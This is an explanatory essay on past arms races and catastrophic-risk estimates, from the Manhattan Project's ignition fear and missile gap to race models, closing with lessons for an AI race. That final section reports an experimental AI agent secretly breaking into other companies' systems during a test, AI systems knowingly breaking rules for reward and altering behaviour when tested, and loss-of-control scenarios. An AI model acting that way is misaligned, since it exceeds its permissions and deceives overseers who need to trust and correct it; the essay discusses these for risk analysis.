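Popp and colleagues used the Manhattan Project's costs and workforce to estimate what Germany could have done. They think a uranium bomb was out of reach, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 only if an aggressive programme had begun by about mid-1940. They also argue that the German scientists never understood how a bomb would work. Walker thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, and Popp and colleagues sharply disagree. But neither side thinks Germany built the factories a bomb required.

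British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). The evidence came in fragments, and Preston (2017) attributes the scale of the Allied effort to this uncertainty combined with fear of the worst case. The Americans were also hiding an enormous project of their own, so Germany's silence about a bomb cannot have reassured them much.

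General Groves sent a team called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and look for evidence of a German bomb programme. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists would not talk, but the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. By the end of the war Alsos had collected about 400 secret German reports and found no trace of even the early stages of a weapon.

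### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the reports in it were false, agreed not to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

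The Nuclear Museum calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. He said others stayed mostly out of curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Forty years later, he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

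Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that fear of a German bomb was already fading in 1943 and that many of the scientists were beginning to fear what would follow the war.

Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test in July 1945, and no other country was close to building a bomb, including Japan, whose project had about 100 researchers. So if any risk remained that the test would ignite the atmosphere, the project's leaders accepted it after the race that had justified it was over. They still had other reasons to hurry, including the war in the Pacific and, for Groves at least, the Soviet Union.

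The Germans had made the opposite mistake. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German scientists interned by the British after the war believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces a secretly recorded exchange in which Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Yet in 1942 he had argued for continuing the research because the Americans were probably working on it too. Refugees in America used the same argument, but it won Heisenberg only a small budget.

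### The Soviet bombs

American intelligence had judged the German project correctly by the end of 1944, but it misjudged the Soviet one. Houghton found a consensus among intelligence officers, scientists, soldiers and politicians that the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was 1953, almost four years after the Soviets actually tested one.

Spies such as Klaus Fuchs are part of the reason American leaders misjudged how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The Americans also put too much trust in their control of uranium. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but lower-grade ore is common. Soviet troops also found uranium in Germany, and the head of the Soviet programme thought it had brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

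This surprise made it harder to persuade anyone that the United States could wait to build a hydrogen bomb. When Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, the Soviet Union had a serious project but no hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov had proposed a design in 1948 that wrapped layers of uranium and fusion fuel around an atomic bomb. Within a month of Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered work on Sakharov's bomb and on a second design, similar to Teller's original Super, that turned out to be a dead end.

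The Soviet layered bomb exploded in August 1953 with a force of about 400 kilotons. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (Girlando, 2026) counts this as the Soviets matching the American hydrogen bomb within ten months, but fission supplied most of the Soviet bomb's energy, and designers could not have made it much more powerful than a megaton. The American Mike device had been about 25 times as powerful, and its two-stage design could be scaled up almost without limit. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb, which yielded about 1.6 megatons, until 22 November 1955, 20 months after the American Bravo test.

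Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used these dates in *The Advisors* (1976) to argue that Truman could safely have followed his scientific advisers. The United States could already match the Soviet bomb of August 1953, because it had exploded a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons two weeks after Mike. York thought that if the Americans had waited for that Soviet test before starting work on the Super, they would have had one at about the same time as the Soviets, or at worst some months later. In the meantime they would have had more than a thousand atomic bombs.

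The timing in York's argument is plausible, since 27 months passed between the two Soviet tests and the Americans took about 20 months to get from Teller and Ulam's idea to the Mike test. But his argument also requires somebody to have had that idea without a crash programme.

In the best-known reply to hopes of mutual restraint, Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American decision to hold back as a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have exploited it as soon as they could. This is strong evidence against Fermi and Rabi's hope that a pledge might stop both sides. It weakens York's argument less, because his worst case already assumed that the Soviets would go ahead at full speed.

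York also described a more hopeful case, in which the Soviets would have taken longer without design hints from Mike's debris. Soviet designers later said they had learned nothing useful from the debris, so this part of his argument looks weak.

The advisers had also been too optimistic, because the Russians took only about six years. York was probably right that waiting would not have put the country in much danger, but Truman did not have the dates York used and would have had to trust estimates from people who had just been wrong by four years.

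### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. The CIA had warned earlier in the year that a satellite was possible, but the launch still surprised most American officials. The Soviet lead in testing was real, since no American ICBM flew its full range until November 1958.

American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force by assuming that the Soviets would build missiles as fast as they could. In 1958 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. By August 1960 they could no longer agree on a figure for mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the Air Force about 200. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

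Satellites settled the question. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first film in August 1960, and within months it had photographed Baikonur, including the damage from the R-16 explosion, according to The Space Review. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, remembered the estimate as four missiles at a single site, compared with about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate doesn't match his memory, but four is close to the number the Soviets actually had ready for war. Both the agencies' estimate and Ellsberg's figure were small fractions of the forecast.

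General Power had wanted nuclear-armed bombers in the air because he feared those missiles, yet the Chrome Dome flights began about six weeks after the new estimate.

His fear had some basis by then, because the R-16 entered service that November. But by the end of 1965 the Americans had about four times as many ICBMs on alert as the Soviets had R-16s, and the Soviets did not catch up until the end of the decade. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. His administration soon admitted that the gap favoured the United States, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

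### Why the mistakes happened

Secrecy is the simplest explanation, and in the Soviet case Khrushchev was also bluffing. The R-16 missile exploded 15 days before the 1960 US presidential election, and the Soviet government hid the disaster, from which American voters could have learned a good deal about Soviet missiles. American secrecy made the misunderstanding worse. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of the spy-plane photographs, but he would not reveal them to win the argument.

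Officials often filled the gaps that secrecy left in their knowledge with the worst case, because overestimating the enemy wasted money, while underestimating him might lose a war. This reasoning is weaker if racing is itself dangerous, because a false alarm then does more harm than wasting money. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl make a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), which is that the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up were sprints against rivals who were not sprinting, and that both brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

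Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. Their criticism is fairer for the years after 1943, when evidence about the German bomb program was available but few people wanted to act on it. They also note that the government sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts about the missile gap.

Some of the people raising the alarm stood to gain from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), an article about American claims that China is racing, cites past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap fits this pattern, because the Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers and would operate most of the new American missiles. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for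 money and so had an interest in low estimates, which means these interests alone can't show who was right. The scientists who feared a German bomb had little to gain, and many of them were refugees from Hitler.

None of this explains why the projects outlasted the beliefs that started them. Matthew Rendall offers a reason in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which he summarised online in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival, and by the time most agreed that it did, governments had come to depend on it. Each generation gets most of the benefit of nuclear deterrence and passes much of the risk to later ones, so no generation has a strong reason to give it up.

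Rendall's argument fits the Minuteman build-up better than the last months of the Manhattan Project, when nobody yet depended on the bomb. Rotblat's colleagues mostly stayed on the project because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

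## How the odds were estimated and weighed

A leader who goes ahead with a dangerous project for fear of a rival has to weigh the chance that the project ends in disaster against the chance that stopping it lets the rival win. Leaders were often wrong about how likely the rival was to win, and most never put a figure on the risk of disaster.

| Case | Harm feared | Odds stated | How people reached them | Who decided | Who bore the risk | What happened |
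|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air, 1942–1945 | End of life on Earth | "Three in a million" (disputed); "impossible" (Bethe) | Heat calculations, which gave no probability | Compton, Oppenheimer and other project leaders | Everyone alive | No ignition; later work proved it impossible |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Fallout on inhabited atolls | None; "remote possibility" | Wind forecasts and the earlier Mike test | Clarkson and Graves | Islanders, fishermen, test staff | Hundreds irradiated |
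| Explosions in space, 1958–1962 | Blinded onlookers, a damaged radiation belt | None | Theory and three small tests | Eisenhower, then Kennedy | Islanders, astronauts, satellite owners | New belt lasted years and ruined satellites |
| R-16 missile, 1960 | Explosion on the pad | None | Managers' judgement | Nedelin | About 250 people near the missile | 92 deaths, perhaps more |
| Airborne alert, 1958–1968 | Accidental nuclear explosion, scattered plutonium | "Approaches zero"; one in 100 million per weapon | Accident records and trust in separate safeguards | Strategic Air Command, with presidents' approval | Crews and people under the routes | Five crashes, no nuclear explosion |
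| Cuba and the false alarms, 1962–1983 | Nuclear war | "One out of three" to even (Kennedy); one in 100 (Bundy) | Personal judgement | Kennedy and Khrushchev, later duty officers | Most of the world | No war |
| Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1, 1967 | Death of a crew | None | Past success; a vote among designers | NASA managers; Mishin and a state commission | The crews | Four deaths |
| Apollo 8 and the N1, 1968–1972 | Loss of a crew or a rocket | "Fifty-fifty" (Kraft); one in three of not returning (Anders) | Personal judgement, recalled later | Low, Webb and Paine; Soviet ministers and designers | Three astronauts; launch workers | Apollo 8 returned; all four N1s failed |

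Nobody gave odds in four of the eight cases, and most of the figures in the other four are guesses. Only Compton is said to have set a limit in advance on the risk he would accept.

Bethe denied that there had ever been a probability of three in a million, but Compton may still have named the figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that Compton could easily have corrected Pearl Buck's article and apparently never did. Compton lived for another three years and was still lecturing in his last month, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked Bethe about this in 2000 through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. It probably was too large as an estimate of the danger,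 but no one can work out from physics how much risk to tolerate.

AI Impacts also quotes one of the project's scientists complaining that the question "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that officials there kept sending it back.

### The break-even rule

One way to weigh such a choice is to compare expected losses, which means multiplying each loss by its chance. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead causes the catastrophe, and *C* the number of lives the catastrophe would cost. Let *L* be the lives lost if the rival wins, and *dq* the extra chance of that loss from holding back. Going ahead then costs *p* × *C* lives on average and holding back costs *dq* × *L*, so it makes sense to go ahead only if

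*p* < (*dq* × *L*) / *C*

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

Any figures for the atomic bomb have to be partly invented. Suppose that stopping the Manhattan Project would have raised Hitler's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that his victory would have killed 10 million people. Stopping would then have caused a million deaths on average. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the break-even probability of the bomb killing everyone would have been about 1 in 2,300.

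By that standard Compton was very cautious, since his limit was about 145 times stricter. AI Impacts calculates that a three-in-a-million chance still means about 7,000 expected deaths, but that is far fewer than a million.

The answer depends heavily on *dq*, which is also the hardest number to know. By the end of 1944 the Alsos team had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. If stopping would by then have raised Hitler's chances by only one in 10,000, the break-even probability drops to about one in 2.3 million, and Compton's three in a million would have been too high. (The war with Japan gave the project another reason to continue, with its own *L*.)

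Leaders often asked about the wrong quantity. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", which was not a question about *dq*. York did address it when he argued that the United States could safely have waited, which implies that *dq* was small even though the Soviets were certain to get the bomb.

Stopping also doesn't remove the danger if the rival then runs the same risk, so Ord's point about a secret German test changes the calculation. If there was an even chance that Germany would have tested a bomb anyway, an American halt would have removed only half the danger of ignition, and the break-even probability would double to about 1 in 1,150.

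The rule is simpler for Cuba because *C* and *L* were both mainly the loss from nuclear war, so they cancel out. Confronting Khrushchev made sense only if leaving the missiles in place would have raised the chance of a later war by more than the crisis itself did. Kennedy may have believed this, since he worried about what Khrushchev would do next in Berlin. But if he put the odds of war at one in three, he would have had to think that leaving the missiles there added an even greater risk.

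Far fewer lives were at stake in the local accidents, so a high *p* can be acceptable. Three volunteers might reasonably have accepted much worse odds on Apollo 8 than a president could accept for a continent. The R-16 launch still fails the test, because launching by the anniversary instead of some weeks later gained the Soviet Union no military advantage. That made *dq* zero, so no extra risk to the people on the pad was worth taking.

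In 1974, a committee asked biologists to halt certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The biologists had almost no rival to consider. They had no theory for determining how dangerous the experiments were, and many doubted that there was any danger, but AI Impacts reports that they kept to the pause. The committee's chairman, Paul Berg, later said that they had overestimated the risks but that caution had been sensible because they had no data.

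The rule has at least two weaknesses. It treats a small chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain loss of the same expected number of lives, and Kent argues that most people are more risk-averse than that. It also adds up lives regardless of whose they are. A farmer in a neutral country bore as much of the risk of ignition as anyone in Chicago, but had less to gain from an Allied bomb.

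### Counting people not yet born

If the air had burned, nobody would have been born afterwards. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the loss of these future people is the greater part of the loss, because the Earth could remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations.

Kent roughly estimated that there could be 10¹⁷ future people (a hundred million billion), assuming a steady population of 10 billion, 100-year lives and another billion years of human existence. If *C* is that number and stopping the Manhattan Project would have caused the same million expected deaths, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 100 billion. A risk at Compton's limit would then mean 300 billion expected deaths.

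Kent wanted far stricter risk limits than physicists were using, even without counting the lives of future generations. He criticized the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance was below two in 100 million over ten years and called this a safe bound. Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public.

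He then took the British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Applied consistently to everyone alive, the rules would cap the yearly risk of extinction at about one in 10¹⁵. Counting future people too would lower the cap to one in 10²².

Kent admitted that his figures left out benefits, which are much larger in a war against Hitler than in a physics experiment. He also found it hard to say who suffers when people are never born. He asked readers whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Anyone who answers yes already gives future people a lot of weight.

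However, future people should be counted in both *L* and *C*. If a Nazi victory would have permanently destroyed one hundredth of the value of everything to come, then *L* is a hundredth of *C*, and with *dq* at one in ten the break-even probability is back up to 1 in 1,000. So the result depends mostly on whether defeat would have been permanent. In his remark about preferring slavery under the Nazis, Compton seems to assume that people could eventually recover from it.

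### When the calculation may be wrong

So far *p* has been a known number. In practice it comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the true chance of a catastrophe *X* in terms of whether the argument *A* is sound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first part is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the same product for the case where the argument is wrong.

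Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's estimate.

To gauge how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives are at stake. The lithium-7 mistake at Castle Bravo is better evidence, because the other errors are everyday ones in different fields. Ord says the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 per cent. He doubts that anyone could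 have promised that, because the same laboratory later got Bravo wrong after much longer study.

The lithium mistake is good evidence that excellent physicists can overlook a reaction, but weaker evidence that they were wrong about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bravo's yield was two and a half to three times the prediction, while Bethe's argument could have failed only if he had misjudged the temperature by a factor of roughly 100,000. Bravo is also famous because the calculation failed, so we can learn little from it about how many calculations succeeded.

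A second argument helps if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. Suppose that Bethe's argument about temperature and the argument about heat loss each had a 1 in 10 chance of a serious flaw, and that the flaws were independent. Both would then be flawed 1 time in 100. If the air would have burned in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the chance of ignition would be 1 in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit but well below 1 in 2,300. All three inputs are guesses, and the same small group of physicists worked on both arguments, so their mistakes may not have been independent.

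The true risk could also be lower than the report says, but an estimate already close to zero leaves almost no room below it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also discusses the objection that this reasoning would forbid nearly everything, since anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way in which that could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. Teller's worry was different because he had a specific reaction in mind.

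### How a lead buys safety

The break-even rule applies to one side's choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams choosing at once. They designed the model for a race to build artificial intelligence, but say it applies to other races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

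When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, leaving its project a one in five chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader has a two in five chance of success, and the second team values that success half as much as its own. Both options are worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to catch up, and the leader has no need to go below 0.4.

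With enmity at 1, the same lead gives a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

In the model, more information about capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities that range from 0 to 1, disaster happens half the time if neither team knows either team's capability. If both teams know both capabilities, it happens two thirds of the time, because teams that can see they are close cut their precautions.

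The Moon race fits fairly well. The two sides were close in 1967 and 1968, knew a good deal about each other's flights, and saved time on testing. Compton's remark about slavery also fits, since it implies that enmity should stay below 1 even towards the Nazis.

During the Manhattan Project, the Americans had an enormous lead from 1942 onwards, which should have allowed them to take every precaution, but they thought they might be behind. Ord describes a case in which this ignorance made things worse. After Fermi's reactor worked in December 1942, American scientists feared that the Germans had started one years earlier and might use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the leading physicists were working out which substances would make the best poison for an American version of the attack. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that the Germans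 were unlikely to try it.

More information could also have done harm. Ord thinks that if the Germans had known about the American programme in 1942, they would very probably have expanded their own. A race speeds up when one side learns that its rival is close, and slows down if the rival turns out to be far behind. The Americans would have been reassured to know the truth about Germany after 1942 and about Soviet missiles in 1960, but not about the first Soviet atomic bomb.

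The model is least useful for the R-16 and Soyuz 1 because it assumes that a disaster ruins everyone. Those accidents hurt the team that had cut corners and, if anything, helped its rival, so purely selfish competitors should have been more careful.

### Why survival proves little

The world came through all eight cases, but each good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that a gamble carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster or almost none. After the gamble succeeds, the probability that it carried the 10 per cent risk falls only from 50 per cent to about 47.

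The odds of a disaster are also harder to estimate if it would leave no witnesses. Ord and colleagues recount how the safety case for the Brookhaven collider relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival cannot show that such collisions are safe, because even if they often destroyed planets, anyone considering the question would be living on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety case.

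Avoiding a disaster is weak evidence that it was unlikely if nobody would have survived to record it. This problem applies fully to igniting the atmosphere. Physicists later measured how nitrogen nuclei react, and those measurements would be good evidence that Trinity was safe even if nobody had set off a bomb. The problem applies less to nuclear war, which would probably have left people in many countries to write about it. The absence of nuclear war since 1962 is therefore some evidence that it was unlikely, though the Cuban missile crisis happened only once.

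Near misses are often more informative than the final outcome. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine *B-59*, which was carrying a nuclear torpedo, to surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. According to *The Precipice*, the political officer agreed, and on any of the three other submarines sent to Cuba their agreement would have been enough to fire. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on board *B-59*, and he refused. The book acknowledges that Savitsky might have changed his mind anyway. Knowing only that no torpedo was fired would not reveal how much had depended on Arkhipov being on that submarine.

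Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate of a rare disaster's probability against the smaller, more common accidents it predicts. This check was possible for the airborne alert from 1961, when several safeguards that officials had treated as separate failed in the Goldsboro crash.

### A bomb at half strength

Racing governments sometimes chose the less dangerous version of a project. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapon scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov objected that the tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. A plan to build a 100-megaton bomb emerged at that meeting or soon after.

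The scientists had 16 weeks to design and build the bomb, because Khrushchev wanted the explosion to coincide with a Communist Party congress. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Big Ivan, The Tsar Bomba* describes how they replaced the usual mathematical analysis with approximations and began assembling the bomb while they were still designing it. Shortly before the test, a colleague argued that the bomb would not work, and Sakharov changed the design.

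All this haste made failure more likely, but Sakharov had made the test less harmful by replacing the uranium around the fusion fuel with lead. In most hydrogen bombs, that uranium supplies at least half the energy and most of the fallout. The bomb exploded over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October with a yield of 50 megatons, and using lead cut its fission products by about 97 per cent.

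Sakharov had estimated in 1958 that such tests would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton over 8,000 years, according to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), because neutrons from even a "clean" bomb make some of the carbon in the air radioactive. He assumed that very small doses do harm in proportion to their size, which is hard to check. In *Tsar-Bomb Is 50* (2011), Veselovsky, a veteran of the Soviet weapons laboratory, says the yield was halved because the laboratory's staff realised that a full-size test would harm the northern regions, especially Scandinavia. Both concerns may have contributed to the decision.

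By Sakharov's figure, the 50-megaton test would still cause about 330,000 deaths, nearly 50 times the number implied by Compton's limit. Halving the yield also gave up little. The lead version proved that the full design would work, and the full bomb had almost no military use because the only Soviet aircraft able to carry it could not take it as far as the United States. Under the break-even rule, the second 50 megatons offered no advantage over the Americans to weigh against the harm.

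In the autumn of 1956 Soviet engineers had a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons ready to test. Wellerstein writes that officials postponed the test because they were unsure of its effects and could not forecast the weather that would carry the blast and fallout. The minister who had pushed for the bomb died that December, which may be why nobody revived the plan, and the government ordered the bomb dismantled in 1958.

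The Americans also left their largest designs untested. In July 1954, four months after Bravo, Teller told the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers that his laboratory was working on bombs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons. The advisers were shocked, and one said that such a weapon "would contaminate the Earth". The laboratory planned to test a prototype of the 1,000-megaton bomb in 1956, but the test never took place.

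## What the cases can and cannot say about a race in artificial intelligence

People often use these cases to support opposite policies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) gives both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks such comparisons are leading policy astray.

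Rendall and colleagues use past arms races to argue against one in AI. A country that races may lose, and the attempt may start a war. They treat those two dangers as familiar and add a third, loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Such a system could harm people without being hostile, for instance by using up resources they need while pursuing a goal they had not intended.

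Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier". He thought American AI companies could coordinate with one another fairly easily, but he feared that competition with China would lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks". He compared this to the Manhattan Project, where, by his account, people thought their test might ignite the oxygen in the air and ran it anyway.

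The gas was nitrogen. The physicists did not believe the danger was real, but they accepted a small chance that their theory was wrong. The airborne alert would have been a better example for Zhao's argument, because Strategic Air Command knew that bombers carrying nuclear weapons would sometimes crash.

### Would officials accept a double-digit risk?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism would be worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they would otherwise fall behind a rival. They would like governments to keep the risk near Compton's supposed limit of three in a million.

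A slogan is weak evidence of what officials would do, but the Cuban crisis is stronger evidence. If Sorensen reported him correctly, Kennedy kept up the blockade while putting the odds of war at one in three or worse, though he was also trying to reduce the risk. Compton's remark that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind suggests that at least some people in such a position might refuse a catastrophic risk.

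The ignition fear arose in 1942, when Compton thought the Germans might be ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors place it after Germany's defeat, when there was no longer a German bomb to beat. If Compton set his limit on the acceptable risk in 1942, the case is more encouraging than they suggest, because he was being very strict in the middle of a race. But the only source for the limit is Pearl Buck's article, and nobody had to give anything up to meet it, because the calculations were reassuring.

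A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. With some eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone means 800 million deaths on average. By the break-even rule, going ahead makes sense only if holding back would cause at least as many deaths. Even if holding back raised a rival's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, the rival's victory would have to kill 1.6 billion people to justify going ahead. It is hard to see how a Chinese lead would kill that many unless China lost control of its own AI. That possibility is the best reply that people who favour racing have, and it is the same point Ord makes about a secret German test.

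Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. Nobody sensible would agree, since for a passenger with 40 years left to live, that chance means losing about five months of life on average. The analogy omits the rival that people who want to race believe they face. Also, unlike the people of Rongelap or the neighbours of Fermi's reactor, the passengers are asked first.

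### Which kind of disaster it would be

Most of the eight cases were local accidents, after which engineers could find the cause and try again. Only the risks of igniting the atmosphere and of nuclear war threatened everyone. The lessons of the other cases apply to AI only if people could still try again after losing control of it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that with AI there "may be only one chance to get this right". They mainly fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research to build their successors without human help. They imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. Developers could not repeatedly test the later stages at full scale without running the risk they were trying to measure. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that people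 would probably lose control if they started such a process at full speed with today's safeguards.

Testing AI poses a problem similar to the one at Trinity, where nobody could try a small ignition of the atmosphere first. But the physicists did have a safe experiment available in principle, and Oak Ridge eventually did it. Nitrogen nuclei react the same way in an accelerator as in a fireball, whether or not anybody is measuring them. A test on today's AI may reveal much less about a more capable system. AI also poses a difficulty that bombs and rockets did not, because, according to Rendall and colleagues, leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

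Loss of control could also come slowly. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason such as speed or cost, until they could no longer switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or their own defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as a separate route to the same outcome. There would be no accident to investigate and perhaps no single day when something went wrong. The nearest precedent is governments' growing dependence on the bomb, which Rendall describes.

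### Smaller incidents as warnings

Some local AI accidents have already happened. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had secretly broken into several other companies' systems during a supposedly controlled test. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who studies AI, told Democracy Now! that it was a "canary in the coal mine". More than 1,100 scientists and senior staff of AI companies have asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

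Investigators could at least work in the open. Rendall and colleagues cite two reports dated 26 August 2026 on what appears to be the same incident, one by OpenAI itself and one by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems. By comparison, the Soviet public waited more than 28 years for a published account of the R-16 explosion.

The record gives some reason to doubt that warnings from tests and accidents are enough. Earlier nuclear tests were poor guides to later ones, as Argus was to Starfish Prime and Mike was to Bravo. People also carried on despite warnings, and flights carrying nuclear weapons continued for seven years after the Goldsboro accident. When those flights stopped, missiles were ready to replace them, whereas advanced AI has no ready substitute.

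A small failure is most informative about a larger one when both have the same cause. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for results, and Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that systems knowingly break rules to get the reward. If that is why an agent breaks into a company's computers, a more capable agent trained the same way might do something similar with worse consequences, and the incident is a useful warning. It is weaker evidence about whether a future system would succeed in hiding its actions, because people hear only about the agents that get caught.

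### Personal odds and the Compton constant

After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post in the late summer of 2026, many people outside the field learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Coxon wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported figures of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher for the odds of an AI catastrophe.

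These estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, closer to Bundy's one in a hundred for the Cuban crisis than to the ignition report, which used known laws of physics and deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has equations for how a superintelligent system would behave. The estimates also cover different events, since some people mean extinction and others mean any loss of control or a major disaster caused by criminals using AI.

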